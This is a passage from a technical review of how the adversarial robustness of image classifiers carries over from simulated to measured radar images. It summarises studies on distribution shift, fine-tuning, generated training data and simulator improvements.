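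Accuracy on changed images was also a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck and PLAT, two leading methods for recognising damaged photographs. Without an attack, CARD-Deck classified 83.5% of the changed images correctly and PLAT 80.3%, compared with 64.6% for a small network with standard adversarial training. Under attack, CARD-Deck scored 0.5%, PLAT 0.0% and the adversarially trained network 30.2%. PLAT and the adversarially trained network both use the ResNet18 design, so the design can't explain the difference between them. Many radar papers would call all three "robust" based on their accuracy without an attack.

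The team also found a pattern that could help when measured images have no labels. They compared how often pairs of adversarially trained networks gave the same answer under attack, before and after the test images changed. A straight line relating the two rates of agreement explained 99% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1 and 95% under one kind of noise. Earlier work had used the same pattern to estimate clean accuracy without labels. Radar engineers could try this on unlabelled measured images, but they would need many recognisers trained on the same simulated set, and the method might fail if all of them made the same mistakes.

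Li and colleagues also extended their straight lines to a hypothetical network that resists every attack on the standard images. They predicted that its robust accuracy on the changed images would be 66% for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget and only 43% for ImageNet. These forecasts are much less certain than the trends, because no network is close to full robustness on the standard images, and the trend could easily bend near that point. The best ImageNet network in the study had a robust accuracy of about 60% on the standard images, and the networks in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, reach at most 64% at the same budget.

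### Unfamiliar styles, places and hospitals

The networks in OODRobustBench mostly learned from one collection of photographs. Alhamoud and colleagues instead trained each network on several kinds of image and tested it on a kind not used in training. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same types of object, so a network might train on the other three styles and be tested on photographs. OfficeHome also mixes styles, VLCS combines several photograph collections, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. In a medical test, the networks learned to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and were tested on images from a fifth.

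All the networks started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from images attacked with five steps of PGD, under an L∞ budget of 2/255. Robust accuracy is the average over four training runs, measured with AutoAttack at the same budget.

Much of the robustness carried over. On PACS, adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy of 76.0% on the familiar kinds of image and 56.7% on the unseen kind, compared with 1.6% and 0.3% for ordinary networks. A second form of adversarial training, TRADES, gave higher robust accuracy on the familiar images in every dataset, and on the unseen ones too.

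Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen images, from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS and from 44.1% to 27.5% on TerraIncognita. In radar recognisers, by contrast, adversarial training on simulated images raised clean accuracy on measured ones. The difference may arise because the photograph networks had already learned useful features from ImageNet and were trained on several kinds of image, so they had less need of a method that discourages reliance on the quirks of one source.

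### Is the robust loss larger than expected?

Under the margin model, robust accuracy should fall by a larger share than clean accuracy even when adversarial training has worked properly, and the clean loss can be used to predict the robust loss. The next table compares that prediction with the measured results. The first three rows show the most robust network for each budget in Li and colleagues' study, and the others show Alhamoud and colleagues' PGD-trained networks. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy before and after the change.

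| Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Predicted robust accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget | 93.2% to 76.0% | 70.7% to 44.4% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget | 95.5% to 80.0% | 85.0% to 60.8% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% to 45.8% | 59.8% to 23.6% | 25% |
| PACS | 92.8% to 75.3% | 76.0% to 56.7% | 47% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% to 52.2% | 52.3% to 34.0% | 32% |
| VLCS | 79.7% to 69.2% | 58.8% to 47.1% | 46% |
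| TerraIncognita | 71.6% to 27.5% | 52.9% to 4.0% | 14% |
| Tissue, new hospital | 95.3% to 91.4% | 83.3% to 61.0% | 74% |

Robust accuracy lost a larger share of its value than clean accuracy in every row, and more percentage points in every row except OfficeHome. In the first six rows, it ended within about two points of the margin model's prediction or above it. The model accounts for most of the difference between the robust and clean losses, so these rows don't suggest that adversarial training had learned something that failed on the new images. Li and colleagues' description of the problem as "more severe for robustness" is true of the accuracies themselves. The predictions are rough, because most of the accuracies are averages over several sets of images and the model works best for one set at a time.

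The last two rows are different. On TerraIncognita, robust accuracy almost vanished. Part of that shortfall is probably a floor effect, since lucky guesses count towards clean accuracy but rarely survive an attack. The hospital result is harder to dismiss. Clean accuracy fell by only 4 points, so testing only clean images would have made the networks look fit for use in the new hospital. Robust accuracy fell by 22 points, to 13 points below the prediction. TRADES networks also ended 13 points below theirs. The four runs varied by about 4 or 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

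These two tests arguably resemble a simulation gap more than the others do. A new hospital changes how samples are prepared and scanned, but the objects stay the same. A new camera site gives the same animals a different background, as real ground does for a simulated tank. Two cases can't establish a rule, and both train and test on real images. But they suggest that a radar recogniser could keep most of its clean accuracy on measured images while losing far more of its robustness than the margin model predicts.

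### Similar-looking images are not a safe guide

Alhamoud and colleagues also asked whether robustness carries over better when the unseen images look more like the training images. For this they used certified robustness, which gives a guarantee instead of relying on a particular attack. Their method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the class with the highest average score. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class has average probability *p*ₐ and the next class *p*ᵦ, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

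$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the probit transformation. The clearer the lead of the top class under noise, the larger the guaranteed radius *R*. The same idea gives guarantees against rotating, moving or resizing an image.

On PACS, the average certified radius for pixel changes fell by about 6% from the familiar kinds of image to the unseen one. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 25% loss of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, because the team describes the radius as an average over correctly classified images. Misclassified images would therefore be left out of the average radius, but they lower robust accuracy. For the new hospital, the certified loss for pixel changes was about four times as large as on PACS.

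The team measured how alike the images were with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's internal features over two sets of images. A higher FID means the sets are less alike. Of the four PACS tests, the one with photographs as the unseen kind had the highest FID, 34.3, yet certified robustness carried over best in that test. Against small shifts in an object's position, the average radius was even slightly larger on the photographs than on the training images.

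PACS has only four kinds of image, and the photographs may be a special case because ImageNet pretraining already includes more than a million photographs. The result still casts doubt on one common way of judging simulators. The comparisons of simulated and measured SAMPLE images rely on pixel errors and maps of internal features, which might rank two simulators in the wrong order for robustness.

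### A slightly larger change

The experiments above mostly test one fixed change at a time or average over several. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* varied the size of a change in small steps. It added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels, with the standard deviation rising from 0.08 to 0.8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. It trained networks on clean digits and digits with the faintest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods that aim to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, then measured accuracy at every level. "Robustness" in the title refers to this accuracy, without any attack.

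Two methods that score about the same at one level can differ greatly two levels later. At level 4, ResNet-50 networks with ordinary training scored 97.4%, and those trained with spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, scored 97.8%. At level 6, they scored 54.8% and 76.5%. The order can also reverse. Among smaller networks, CAD beat mixup by 94.1% to 93.2% at level 4 but lost to it by 58.6% to 69.2% at level 6. The networks were chosen because they did best at level 4, so some of the decline at later levels is a selection effect, but that can't account for drops of 21 points or more.

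They found similar behaviour in photographs that they altered to imitate low light. Training on strongly altered images sometimes protected a network against all milder changes, but in other cases it helped little and lowered accuracy on the mild ones. This is a reason to test a recogniser trained with domain randomisation at several points in the randomisation range.

Added noise is a much simpler change than a simulation gap, which also moves bright points, removes them or adds false ones. But simulation gaps, like noise, vary in size, and the gap appears to differ between SAMPLE and the MOCEM images. The combination of methods with the best clean accuracy on SAMPLE did very badly when Camus and colleagues tried it with MOCEM images. Robust accuracy might be at least as sensitive to the size of the gap, and a test on SAMPLE alone could not show this.

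### Harmless changes to the pixels

Ding and colleagues showed in 2019 that harmless changes to images, such as stronger saturation, can greatly alter robust accuracy while barely affecting the clean accuracy of ordinary networks. They trained new networks on each version of the images, so they did not test whether robustness carries over from one version to another.

In a comparison that is particularly relevant to radar, they trained networks on small pictures of clothes in full greyscale and on versions that kept only the outlines, as white lines on black.

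| Pictures of clothes | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines hold less information, so ordinary networks classified them less accurately. But a small change to a pixel can't turn black into white, and adversarial training barely reduced accuracy. Raeker and colleagues do something loosely similar with radar images, keeping only the 500 strongest pixels. This might raise robust accuracy on simulated images without making the recogniser any better on measured ones, especially if the simulator puts the strongest pixels in the wrong places.

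Ding and colleagues found that saturation still affected robust accuracy when they let the attacker change pixels beyond pure black and white. The effect therefore isn't explained by saturation pushing pixels towards those limits, where an attacker has less room to alter them.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies cover larger networks and training sets. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much training data lowered the average success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, and a network ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. The attacks needed no access to the network and included random noise, masks, ordinary image damage and changes of artistic style. Most of these are closer to the changed test images of OODRobustBench than to a white-box attack, so the result doesn't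 show what happens when an attacker optimises a perturbation on an unfamiliar kind of image.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies data with a misleading link between object and background. In one setting, the link holds for 95% of the training images but not in the test set, so a classifier that relies on it loses accuracy. The paper compares classifiers trained on perturbed images with classifiers trained on clean ones, starting from evidence that defending against attacks can make this loss worse. "Distribution robustness" here means accuracy on the changed images. MSTAR is similar because the ground helps to identify the vehicle, which suggests that adversarial training won't necessarily make a recogniser ignore the ground.

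### Training on generated images

Since 2021, many of the most robust networks have been trained partly on artificial images. Researchers train a generative model, usually a diffusion model, on the CIFAR-10 training photographs so that it can turn random noise into realistic pictures. They use it to produce a million or more new images, label them, and train a classifier adversarially on the generated and real images together. They then attack the classifier on real test photographs.

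The extra images help because adversarial training needs a lot of data. In Ding and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on new photographs was still rising when they trained on the full training set. By 2021, the third-best CIFAR-10 network in *RobustBench* had trained on a million generated images. It reached 64.6% robust accuracy, and the top network, which had used additional real photographs, reached 66.6%.

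The next table gives Li and colleagues' results on whether this gain survives a change of test images. It compares four networks of the same design and size, trained on CIFAR-10 under an L2 budget of 0.5. The last column gives robust accuracy on the changed images as a share of robust accuracy on the standard ones.

| Additional training images | Robust accuracy, standard images | Robust accuracy, changed images | Share kept |
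|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 52.2% | 70% |
| Real photographs | 82.4% | 57.9% | 70% |
| Generated, 2021 method | 80.4% | 56.8% | 71% |
| Generated, 2023 method with better diffusion models | 85.0% | 60.8% | 72% |

Training on generated images raised robust accuracy on both sets of real photographs, and by 2023 it had raised it more than training on additional real images. But it hardly changed the share of robust accuracy that survived the change in test images. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so we can't tell the exact effect of the images from the table. However, the real and generated images in the middle rows come from the same study, and their results are close. Across a wider range of networks, Li and colleagues found no clear advantage for additional real images over generated ones, except against types of attack that the networks hadn't trained on.

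All four networks also trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so the measured fraction of their training data was well above zero. Training only on generated images is a harder test, and closer to the situation of a radar recogniser with no measured images. The results there are less encouraging. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, networks trained on generated images were usually easier to attack than those trained on real ones.

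### Why a generator is not a simulator

Good results with generated photographs don't necessarily carry over to simulated radar images, because the two are made differently. Training adjusts a generative model wherever its output differs from real images, so the model learns to reproduce real noise, blur, contrast and backgrounds without anyone having to describe them. A physics simulator computes an image from a description of the vehicle, the ground and the sensor. If nobody compares its output with measured images, errors in that description, such as a wrong material or a missing bumper, go uncorrected.

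Generated and simulated images therefore also have different errors. One generated picture of a truck may have a smeared wheel, and the next a different fault. Because these faults vary from image to image, they act somewhat like noise, and a classifier can't learn to associate them with the class. A simulator's faults repeat, like the false bright echoes from the spoilers of Camus and colleagues' BTR60, so a network can learn them as a sign of the class.

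Generated photographs are also close to the real photographs that the generator learned from, so adversarial training on them has a good chance of making a network robust to attacks on real test images. Simulated images may be too different from measured ones for this robustness to carry over.

The generator's advantage depends on having measured images that military users lack. A generator fitted to measured images of a T-72 can produce more images of that T-72, but it has no information about a vehicle nobody has measured or a viewing angle far from any in its training set. A simulator can produce images in both cases. The gains in the table above are therefore evidence for adding artificial images to a measured set that already covers the targets, but only weak evidence for replacing that set with simulation.

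## What narrows the gap, and does it preserve robustness?

Almost every published attempt to narrow the simulation gap reports only clean accuracy. The one exception in radar tested recognisers on attacked images, but those images were simulated. For the other remedies, we can only judge the effect on robustness from how they work or from experiments on photographs.

### Adding measured images

The simplest remedy is to put some measured images into the training set. On SAMPLE's usual split, ordinary networks trained only on simulated images have a clean accuracy of about 50% on measured images. Accuracy is about 85% when the measured fraction of the training set, K, is 0.05, which is about 40 of the 806 images, or four per vehicle type. From K = 0.1, accuracy is above 90%.

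This curve is probably steeper than an armed force could expect. SAMPLE's measured training images show the same individual vehicles as its test images, on the same ground and from almost the same angles. Four radar images of an enemy tank taken in another country would do less to help a recogniser identify the next tank.

Robust accuracy would probably rise more slowly with K. A labeled measured image gives the network the right answer for one image, but a robust network must be right for every image within the perturbation budget around it. Ding and colleagues found that robustness learned from few images carries over poorly to new ones. Also, at K = 0.05, 95% of the images perturbed during adversarial training would be simulated. Plotting robust accuracy against K would take little extra work, because SAMPLE already has the 539 measured test images to attack.

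### Pretraining and fine-tuning

An engineer can train on the two kinds of image in sequence instead of mixing them. The network first learns from plentiful simulated images (pretraining), then continues from those weights on a few measured images (fine-tuning). The measured images are then needed only to correct what the simulator got wrong.

Raeker and colleagues tested pretraining on simulated images with five vehicle types that SAMPLE and MSTAR share. A network trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images had a clean accuracy of 64.4% on measured MSTAR images, and one trained only on about 45 measured images had 77.2%. Pretraining on the simulated images and fine-tuning on the measured ones gave 90.6%. In a test with all ten MSTAR vehicles and a simulated set made to match them, pretraining on the simulated set and fine-tuning on 10% of the measured training images did as well as training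 on 20% of the measured images alone.

The simulated images need to show the vehicle types the network will be tested on. When the team pretrained on simulated images of five types, then fine-tuned and tested on five others, pretraining helped only slightly. This is consistent with a network learning a little about radar images in general from simulation and a lot about particular vehicles.

Raeker and colleagues also tried freezing some layers, which means leaving their weights unchanged during fine-tuning. With 5% to 10% of the measured images, freezing a few early layers raised clean accuracy slightly. With more measured images, fine-tuning every layer worked better. Freezing most of the network gave the lowest accuracy. They didn't attack any of these networks, but the choice of which layers to freeze matters a great deal for robustness.

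### Does fine-tuning erase robustness?

There is good reason to expect fine-tuning on clean images to reduce robustness. An adversarially trained network learns to ignore faint differences between classes because an attacker can cancel them. Fine-tuning has no attacker, so using those differences lowers the loss again, and the network is likely to start using them.

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) experimented on CIFAR photographs. They reset the last few blocks of layers in adversarially trained networks and retrained those blocks on clean images. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the last block or two, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more. *CARTL* (2021) describes the same pattern when a network moves to a new task, such as from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house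 numbers. Fine-tuning the last few layers improved both clean and robust accuracy. Fine-tuning more layers kept raising clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell to almost zero.

So the early layers hold most of the robustness, and freezing them helps preserve it. How much survives depends on how closely the new task resembles the old one. The next table shows results from Shafahi and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer, on clean images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, or up to 5 in the ImageNet rows.

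| Frozen layers learned from | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes, adversarial training | The same 50 classes | 65.0% | 25.2% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes, adversarial training | The other 50 classes | 58.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 22.7% |
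| ImageNet, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 0.01% |

The networks with robust frozen layers kept some resistance even though the second stage included no attacks, but much less than adversarial training on the new task would have given. A network of the same design as the ImageNet ones, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, reached 53.1% robust accuracy under the same budget, more than twice the 22.7% in the table.

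Shafahi and colleagues also preserved robustness without freezing layers, by retraining whole networks with lifelong learning methods, which discourage a network from drifting away from what it learned before. This improved the clean accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100 network by about 2% without loss of robustness. Fine-tuning on attacked images of the new task gave more robustness when there were many new images per class. When there were very few, retraining only the last layer on clean images gave better clean and robust accuracy and was about three times as fast.

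An engineer who tracks only clean accuracy won't notice the loss of robustness. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, repeatedly attacked networks during fine-tuning, covering 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. The starting network was pretrained on 14 million photographs without adversarial training, and the attack budget was only 1/255. On a dataset of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy levelled off at about 90% within 1,000 steps, by which time the best point to stop for robustness had already passed.

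They also tested networks on unattacked pictures in styles that the fine-tuning hadn't included. Accuracy on these pictures closely followed ordinary accuracy and showed no such trade-off. A radar team could therefore see accuracy on new measured images stay high while robust accuracy fell sharply.

*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) reports that on most of its datasets, networks fine-tuned from ordinary ImageNet weights had higher clean accuracy but were easier to attack than networks trained from scratch. Radar networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights may have the same weakness.

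The sources disagree about whether adversarial pretraining lowers clean accuracy. In the table, ordinary pretraining gives higher clean accuracy every time. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found that adversarially pretrained networks did better on the new task, especially when it had few training images. The results probably differ because this study fine-tuned three blocks of the network, which let the robust features adapt, while Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The 2020 result is encouraging for a team with few measured images, but it concerns clean accuracy, and fine-tuning that many blocks may remove the robustness.

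Freezing most of the network best preserved robustness on photographs, but on radar it gave Raeker and colleagues their worst clean accuracy. The frozen layers in the photograph experiments had learned from real photographs, whereas a radar recogniser's would have learned from simulated images. Freezing can only preserve resistance that already works on measured images, and nobody has measured how much of the resistance learned in simulation does. If a recogniser's resistance is specific to the simulator's version of a T-72, it would be better to let the layers change and train on attacked measured images in the second stage, even though there are few of them.

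### Better and more varied simulation

Improving the simulation requires no measured images of the target. In 2025, Camus and colleagues combined images from MOCEM and Salsa in one training set, hoping each simulator's errors would offset the other's. This was plausible because MOCEM omits echoes that fit none of its standard shapes, while Salsa's rays can miss small parts of the vehicle. Salsa also followed up to five bounces in this study, compared with three for MOCEM.

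Salsa alone gave a clean accuracy of 86.35% on measured MSTAR images, and combining the two simulators gave 87.91%, or about 50 more correct images out of 3,203. I think the gain is small because both simulators used the same 3D models and materials. Combining them can reduce errors in how the echoes are computed, but it can't correct errors in the shared models, such as a turret of the wrong shape. The least accurate classes were the two tanks, at 81.7% for the T-62 and 76.1% for the T-72, while the D7 bulldozer reached 99%. A second 3D model of each tank might help more than a second simulator.

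In 2026, Camus and colleagues varied the ground under the vehicle, which changes the echoes that bounce between the ground and the hull (electromagnetic coupling). They simulated nine rough surfaces, from tarmac to extremely rugged terrain. Recognisers trained on a single surface reached between 82.3% and 86.4% clean accuracy on MSTAR, with an average of 84.9%. Recognisers trained with a randomly chosen surface each time averaged 86.5%, as good as the best single surface, so engineers would not have to guess the right one. Averaging the answers of five such recognisers gave 87%.

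This study contains the one test of a remedy on attacked images. The team simulated counterparts of the 3,203 MSTAR test images on each kind of ground, perturbed them adversarially, and gave them to both sorts of recogniser:

| Training ground | Ground in the attacked test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One surface | The same kind | 93.0% |
| One surface | A different kind | about 89% |
| Nine surfaces, chosen at random | All nine kinds | 93.6% |

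Varying the ground kept accuracy under attack from falling when the ground changed. This result is useful, but Camus and colleagues used simulated images and did not state the attack budget. They also evaluated both sorts of recogniser on the same attacked images. If they didn't recompute the perturbations for each recogniser, most of the recognisers faced only a transfer attack, which is usually weaker than a white-box one.

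*Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, the team's 2024 paper, describes a program that avoids simulating the ground. It places one to three simulated vehicles in each measured MSTAR background, cuts out the ground where each vehicle's shadow falls, and adds sensor noise and blur. The team also trained the detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, against FGSM attacks. The method needs measured images of the ground but not of the vehicles.

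On measured vehicles in measured backgrounds, average precision was 89.3% for Faster R-CNN and 91.4% for RetinaNet when a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by a quarter. Requiring an overlap of one half lowered Faster R-CNN to 49.2% and RetinaNet to 83.2%. At the looser threshold, both detectors did better on measured vehicles than on simulated ones, so there was no sign of a simulation gap. Detection is an easier test of a simulator than recognition, since a detector only has to tell a vehicle from the ground, not a T-72 from a T-62.

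The detectors could have been recognizing pasted vehicles by their edges. To check this, the researchers built test scenes from whole MSTAR images, which show each measured vehicle on its original ground. Average precision was 98.3% and 85.1%. They reported no attack on these detectors, and "robust" in the title refers to performance on unattacked measured images.

### Worst-case settings and worst-case pixels

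Random settings rarely produce the combinations that confuse a recogniser most, so Clark and colleagues search for damaging backgrounds and sensor settings. Their search has the same structure as adversarial training against pixel changes, but it prepares a recogniser for different kinds of change.

| | Worst-case settings | Worst-case pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary chooses | Background and sensor settings | A separate change to every pixel, within a budget |
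| Size of the change | Can be large, if the simulator can produce it | Small, but of any pattern |
| Prepares the recogniser for | Unfamiliar ground, or a noisier or blurrier radar | Deliberate perturbations, and perhaps faint simulator errors |
| Doesn't prepare it for | Patterns that no setting produces | Changes larger than the budget |

A rough calculation shows how little changes to simulator settings overlap with pixel-level attacks. Suppose the clutter rises by 15 decibels, the full range that Camus and colleagues used for domain randomisation in 2022. Its amplitude grows 5.6 times, and on a fourth-root scale a ground pixel at grey level 25 rises to about 38. If 15,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels change this much, the L2 size of the change is about 6.5. The same team's adversarial training used a budget of 2, so its attacker could never have produced such a change. Conversely, an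 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise some pixels by four grey levels and lower their neighbours by four, in a pattern aligned with the network's weights. No type of soil produces that pattern, so the search over settings would never find it.

One could combine the two by searching over both the settings *s* and the pixel perturbation δ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,y)}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{R}}\;\max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(\theta,\, I(v,s)+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

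ADASCA comes close to this but draws *s* at random. The combined search would be slower, and its result would depend heavily on the permitted range ℛ. If ℛ allows clutter strong enough to hide the vehicle, the search will keep returning such clutter, and the network will train on images in which nobody could recognise the vehicle.

Unlike a pixel budget, a search over scenes could imitate the physical attacks that add bright points to an image if it included the positions of corner reflectors around the vehicle. Clark and colleagues search over the background and the sensor instead.

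### Making simulated and measured images look alike

One can alter the simulator's output instead of improving the simulator. A GAN can learn to add the features of measured images to simulated ones, a form of image translation. Camus and colleagues (2025) report that two groups, including their own, reached almost 95% clean accuracy by training recognisers on images refined this way. An earlier method that refined the images with a different type of network reached only 55%.

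The GANs needed measured images to learn from, and Camus and colleagues found that they couldn't refine a type of vehicle absent from those images. The method therefore fails in the case that matters most to an armed force, when it has no measured images of the target. Using measured images also makes the 95% hard to compare with results from simulated images alone. Refinement could also reduce robustness, because a GAN can add faint patterns that help to identify a class, and a recogniser that learns to use them would be easier to attack. Adversarial training on the refined images should discourage this, but neither group's reported figure was measured under attack.

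Scarnati and Lewis changed both the simulated and the measured images. After they removed speckle, reduced the grey levels and transferred clutter, the two kinds of image were closer together on a t-SNE map, and a DenseNet trained without measured images recognised the measured ones better. Of these steps, only clutter transfer can require measured training images. It does so when the clutter comes from measured scenes, but those scenes don't have to contain the target.

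*IRASNet* tries to make the images alike inside the network. Its training set holds SAMPLE's simulated images and altered copies of them, and no measured images. One part of the network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a set of internal features. A second part names the vehicle, and a third, the discriminator, guesses whether the image was an original or an altered copy. Training changes the extractor's weights so as to lower

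$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vehicle}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$$

where ℒ_vehicle is the loss for naming the vehicle, ℒ_copy is the discriminator's loss and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the extractor towards a higher discriminator loss, so it learns features that look the same in original and altered images. This is the only sense in which the method is adversarial. A further module uses masks of the vehicle and its shadow to teach the network to suppress features that come from the ground.

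The full method's reported clean accuracy is 97.40% on SAMPLE's usual measured test set and 96.72% when training and testing cover all 1,345 pairs. These are among the highest figures for training without measured images. An ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same simulated and altered images reached 96.29% on the usual test set, only about six fewer correct images out of 539, so much of the method's accuracy comes from the altered copies. On the larger test, the full method classified about 40 more images correctly than the best ordinary network.

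Removing the ground from the image pixels worked badly. A ResNet50's accuracy on measured images fell from 93.76% to 70.11% when it was given only the segmented vehicle and its shadow, because the segmentation often lost parts of the vehicle. The IRASNet team also placed measured vehicles on new rural and urban clutter, where the ResNet50, using whole images, scored 87.73%, about six points lower than on the original ground.

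These tests change the background, but not in ways chosen to fool the network. Suppressing the ground could also help against an attacker, since most pixels are ground and an L∞ attacker can perturb all of them. But the network computes which regions to suppress from the same image that the attacker perturbs. A white-box attacker could target that step and make the network suppress part of the hull. Running PGD on IRASNet, once on all pixels and once on ground pixels only, would show how much protection the module gives.

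### Choosing the network and the preprocessing

Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, compared more than thirty networks and six ways of preparing the images on SAMPLE, training each combination 100 times on simulated images and testing it on measured ones. The choice of preparation mattered a great deal. Methods borrowed from photography, which only rescale the pixel values, usually did worst because a few very bright pixels dominate the training. Quantisation, which in his version keeps the 400 strongest pixels and rounds them to six levels, usually did best, followed by clipping the extreme values.

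Kreucher found that networks designed for radar generally did better than networks designed for photographs. But in the IRASNet comparison, ResNet18, a network designed for photographs, beat all four radar designs on the usual test, where those four ranged from 85.5% to 94.6%. The two studies used different preprocessing and altered the training images differently, so the ranking of networks on SAMPLE probably depends on those choices. The ranking is also a weak guide to robustness, since the most accurate network in *ARMOR* was less robust than a slightly less accurate one.

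Tests under attack need particular care with quantisation, because it can make a recogniser appear almost perfectly robust. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the network's output is flat almost everywhere. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid this problem by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and applying it only when checking the result.

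Quantisation itself may give no protection. Suppose pixel values are rounded to six evenly spaced levels, 51 grey levels apart, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8. For each pixel, only one direction, up or down, helps the attacker. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 16% of pixels lie within 8 of a threshold in that direction, and each of those moves by 51 when the attacker pushes it over. The average pixel therefore moves by about 8 in the harmful direction, as it would without quantisation. Quantisation would help only if most pixels lay far from the thresholds in measured images as well as simulated ones, and echo strength is one of the things simulators most often get wrong.
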